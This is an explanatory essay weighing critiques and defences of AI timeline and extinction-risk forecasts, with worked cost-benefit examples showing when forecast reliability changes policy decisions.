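Critics argue that nobody has enough evidence to justify a probability for when advanced AI will arrive. Defenders reply that every plan assumes something about the timing, so people who ignore forecasts are still relying on an unstated one. Both are partly right, because some decisions need more reliable forecasts than others. A rough probability may be enough to justify a cheap precaution, but the case for an expensive one often depends on which forecast is right, and no forecaster's track record is good enough to settle that.

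### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a detailed case against in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They discuss estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to researchers or companies making such estimates, but they think governments shouldn't base policy on them, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

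- **Similar past events.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no such class.
- **A reliable theory.** Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable model of AI.
- **A good record.** People may trust a forecaster who has often been right, even without an explanation. But success at predicting elections says little about an event so unlike an election.

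Without any of these, they argue, forecasters are guessing, and their guesses vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also show that a forecaster's record can't reveal whether they overestimate the risk of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but this hardly affects their Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take roughly a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score.

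### From risks to dates

Forecasts of dates mostly avoid that problem, because the probabilities are seldom tiny. Suppose one forecaster gives 20% to events that really have a 20% chance, and another gives them 50%. After about 25 independent questions, the first has a 95% chance of being ahead on the Brier score. A forecasting contest can therefore detect an exaggeration of this size. But AGI is only one event, so the questions have to be about other events, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AGI.

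Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They call forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, "more achievable and meaningful", and think that a forecaster who has predicted several milestones well will probably do so again. Even by their standards, the contests since 2021 are some evidence of whose forecasts to trust about the next few years of AI.

Date forecasters also have slightly more past cases and theory to draw on. They can compare AI with other technologies, though solar power and carbon removal suggest correcting forecasts in opposite directions. Some models use trends in computing power to predict when AGI will arrive, assuming it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the physics of asteroids. Sarma and colleagues add that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders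 of magnitude, so the choice of estimate may largely determine the predicted date. Someone who starts with a different estimate has little reason to accept the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate objection to dates for AGI. When they wrote, the Metaculus forecast was a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with this figure because the question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought such performance would be almost no evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

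*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works, and the bomb changed world politics at once. The paper predicts that AGI will have no clear threshold and that its effects will not be immediate, since businesses have taken decades to adopt earlier technologies of this kind. On this view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently, so a forecast of the date would be of little use.

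Narayanan and Kapoor allow one possible exception: AI that speeds up its own development. They doubt that this will lead to unlimited progress, but say they could be wrong and support early warning systems. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as before, so the exception matters more than it did in 2025. The AI 2027 team's "automated coder" is a milestone of this type, and a company would notice when it could do without its programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against a date for undefined AGI, but much weaker against a date for a milestone this specific.

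### When experts disagree by a century

Another argument against relying on AI forecasts is that experts whose dates differ by a hundred years must mostly be wrong. AI Impacts agrees that individual dates must often be off by decades, but thinks the group's forecast can still be fairly informative.

Suppose ten experts predict AGI at ten-year intervals from 2035 to 2125. Whenever it arrives, at least eight of them will be wrong by more than five years. But two of the ten dates fall before 2050, which implies about a 20% chance of AGI by then, and that could be a sound estimate even though nearly every expert is wrong. The 2016 survey gives this some support, since the researchers were badly wrong about many individual tasks but nearly right about the total.

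Combining forecasts cancels scattered errors but not shared ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to expect it to improve AI forecasts, because most AI forecasters may share the same biases. The 2022 survey shows that this can happen, since the median respondent expected to wait years for things AI could already do. Forecasters can share an error even when their dates vary widely, so the ten experts could disagree by ninety years and still all be thirty years too early.

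Experts also disagree partly about what they are predicting. AI Impacts cites two researchers whom Alexander Kruel interviewed. Pei Wang took human-level AI to mean a system that processes information by roughly the same principles as a person, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson replaced the question with one about when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. A survey that asked only for a year would have recorded their answers as forecasts of the same event.

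### Missing checks and interested parties

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues raise more practical problems. Besides the lack of resolved questions about AGI, they note that single teams or individuals built most of the influential models. Other researchers have criticised these models but have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions, as researchers would in climate science. As part of their case on calibration, Sarma and colleagues quote Armstrong and Sotala's claim that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala withdrew that claim in 2016, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

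Forecasters also depend on companies that have an interest in the results. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score, which led many people in AI Digest's survey to raise their forecasts. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking but released a substantially different version. The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research is in companies' internal records, which outsiders seldom see.

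Forecasts can also change what happens. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip makers knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. An early forecast for AGI may likewise attract money and researchers, and so bring AGI closer. It may also alarm governments into slowing development, and the forecast will then look too early even if it would otherwise have been right.

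This makes forecasts harder to score, but forecasters can reduce the problem by stating their conditions. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows down. Sarma and colleagues recommend also forecasting how the date would change under different policies. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated why this matters with asteroids. If people were sure to divert any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but people would still need to divert them.

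### The forecast that nobody states

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends the use of probabilities by arguing that everyone forecasts, with or without numbers. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make claims about the future, such as that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and she asks by how much. Another reader of their essay similarly objected that no one can be confident restrictions would increase the risk if it can't be estimated.

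The same applies to dates. Sarma and colleagues note that a government that waits to see whether workers lose their jobs before helping them is assuming a long timeline. Because this forecast is unstated, nobody can check it or argue with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who want the state to restrict others must justify their forecasts, while those who want to leave things alone need not. Many people will accept this as a principle of legitimate government. But it doesn't make the second group's unstated forecast any more accurate, and it doesn't apply to a company planning its investments or a student choosing a career.

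Hickman's best example comes from Metaculus, where she works. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Al Jazeera published an article on 9 February saying Russia would not invade, but Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasters can follow the evidence well on a question about a single event. But it is one success that an employee picked afterwards, and forecasters can learn from many earlier wars.

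Hickman also argues that numbers are clearer than words such as "unlikely", which people understand in very different ways. But numbers don't always make a forecast clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have used "optimist" only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

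Some of this dispute is about how people express uncertainty. According to *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, people who worry about AI often report their beliefs directly as probabilities. Their critics believe that some uncertainty is too deep to express this way, and see the numbers as "not just unjustified, but unjustifiable" by the methods used. Someone who says "30%, but this is a guess" and someone who says "nobody knows" may disagree less than they think.

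### Specialists or skilled generalists

Anyone who decides to use forecasts must also decide whose to use. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighting AI specialists' knowledge of the technology above superforecasters' skill at forecasting, or the reverse.

Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in estimates of extinction risk from either specialists or superforecasters, but they preferred the superforecasters' estimates because earlier research had found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. They wrote a year before the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament. Those scores don't support a general preference for either group, though the specialists scored better on AI.

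That advantage applies to forecasts about three years ahead. The conditions for reliable expertise are much better for benchmark scores than for AGI, so there is more reason to trust specialists about next year's systems than about a date decades away. According to the tournament's report, accuracy on short-term questions did not predict views on long-term risk, and months of debate changed few people's minds.

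The choice between experts and superforecasters now makes little difference to the median date of AGI, since the two groups' 2026 forecasts were only three years apart. It matters more for near dates. In 2022, experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. Whether that gap is important depends on the decision someone is using the forecasts to make.

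### When reliability matters

Suppose a country would lose 20 units if AGI arrived before some deadline and its government hadn't prepared, and that preparing would prevent the whole loss. Preparing is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss without it, which is 20 times the probability that AGI arrives before the deadline. If preparing costs 1 unit, the probability must be above 1/20, or 5%. If it costs 6 units, the probability must be above 6/20, or 30%.

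| Forecast | Expected loss without preparation | Prepare at a cost of 1? | Prepare at a cost of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 10 | Yes | Yes |

Two forecasters who disagree by 40 percentage points recommend the same thing if the cost is 1, so the government doesn't need to know who is right or argue about their records. If the cost is 6, they recommend opposite things, and their reliability matters a great deal.

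We can also calculate the value of a better forecast. Suppose the government thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. Its own probability is 30%, and if preparing costs 6, it expects to lose 6 whether or not it prepares. If it could first find out which forecaster was right, half the time it would do nothing and expect to lose 2, and half the time it would prepare at a cost of 6. Its average loss would be 4, so the information is worth up to 2. If preparing costs 1, the information is worth nothing, because the government would prepare whichever forecaster was right.

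By the same method, the choice between experts and superforecasters matters at some costs but not others. At a cost of 1, the experts' forecast of 9% for 2030 would justify preparing, while the superforecasters' 1% would not. At a cost of 6, neither forecast would justify it. AI researchers' survey answers vary enough to matter at both costs. In Adamczewski's merged forecast for full automation by 2048, the median is 20%, but a quarter of respondents give less than 1% and another quarter give more than 60%. The first quarter would not prepare even at a cost of 1, and the second would prepare even at a cost of 6.

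Whether preparing is justified can therefore depend on how an analyst combines such answers. In the earlier example of five people's probabilities for 2050, the mean was 32% and the median 5%. If preparing costs 6, the mean is high enough to justify it, but the median isn't. A government that thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because that is then its own probability.

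A real government would not know the costs and losses so exactly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, stresses that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. If preparation works only half the time, for example, the threshold at a cost of 1 rises from 5% to 10%, and a forecast of 10% no longer settles whether to prepare. If preparation makes matters worse, it is not justified at any probability.

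Very large losses create a different problem. If the loss is 20,000 instead of 20, a cost of 1 is justified at any probability above 0.005%. As the trillion-question example showed, nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether a probability that small is right or hundreds of times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for extinction, where the stakes are enormous and the probabilities may be tiny, and weaker for a forecast such as 20% by 2048.

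Narayanan and Kapoor also treat some dangers as "speculative", meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against giving such risks a low priority. The invented decision supports that objection, because a planner has to act on the 2% until the answer is known. But it also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor want more research, because research is worth funding when the precaution is expensive.

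### Correcting for a bias of unknown direction

Moving a forecast's date to correct for suspected bias makes sense only if the direction of the bias is known. If the forecast is as likely to be too late as too early, the correction should widen the range of dates without moving its middle.

Suppose a forecast spreads the arrival of AGI evenly over the years 2040 to 2060. Past errors suggest that such forecasts are off by ten years, with half too early and half too late. The correct range is then 2030 to 2050 if this forecast is too late, or 2050 to 2070 if it is too early. Giving the two possibilities equal weight spreads the probability evenly from 2030 to 2070.

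| | Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 2040–2060 | 2030–2070 |
| Median | 2050 | 2050 |
| Chance by 2040 | 0% | 25% |
| Chance by 2060 | 100% | 75% |

The correction leaves the median unchanged but may change the advice. If the government's deadline is 2040, the original forecast gives it no reason to prepare. The corrected forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI by then, which justifies preparing at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 6. Doubts about a forecast can therefore be a reason to prepare for AGI to arrive before the forecast date. They are equally a reason to plan for AGI not having arrived by 2060, for instance by not relying on it to pay for pensions.

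If the evidence suggests that a forecast is more likely to be wrong in one direction, a reader should adjust the date that way, but by less than the full error. Suppose a forecast has a median of 2050, with a 70% chance that it is ten years too early and a 30% chance that it is ten years too late. The adjusted median is about 2056, not 2060, and the chance of arrival by 2040 is still 15%. A reader who added ten years would put that chance at zero and skip even cheap preparation.

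The correction is less symmetrical when errors grow with the length of the wait. If a forecast of 20 years could equally well mean 10 or 40, the range extends 10 years earlier and 20 years later. The median wait can stay at 20 years, but the average rises to 25.

### Planning for scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, instead of planning around one date. They compare this with how military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it improbable, because it is plausible, would have serious consequences and requires preparation in advance. They think government agencies should likewise have plans for AGI arriving soon, whatever its exact probability.

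They separate policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules for the near future make sense mainly if AGI is close. For policies like these, they suggest deciding in advance what evidence would prompt a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They advise against automatic responses, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy.

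Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view of forecasts but give similar practical advice. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends "no regret" policies that help whatever happens, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they contrast this approach with "the false comfort of prediction". Both sides recommend the equivalent of the preparations that cost 1 in the invented decision.

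Writers disagree about policies that have downsides. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on who may build or release powerful AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also argues for measures that don't require extraordinary government powers. Sarma and colleagues describe the risks on both sides. Preparing too late could mean dangerous systems without safeguards, but premature rules could favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research in ways that nobody can measure. They also warn that fear of catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of spending.

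Scenario planning doesn't remove the need for probabilities. An agency can't prepare for everything, and when it calls one scenario plausible and another far-fetched, it is already making a rough forecast. But scenario planning can help it avoid decisions that depend on whether the probability is 20% or 35%. Scenario planning also can't make up for a late start. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company heads expect.
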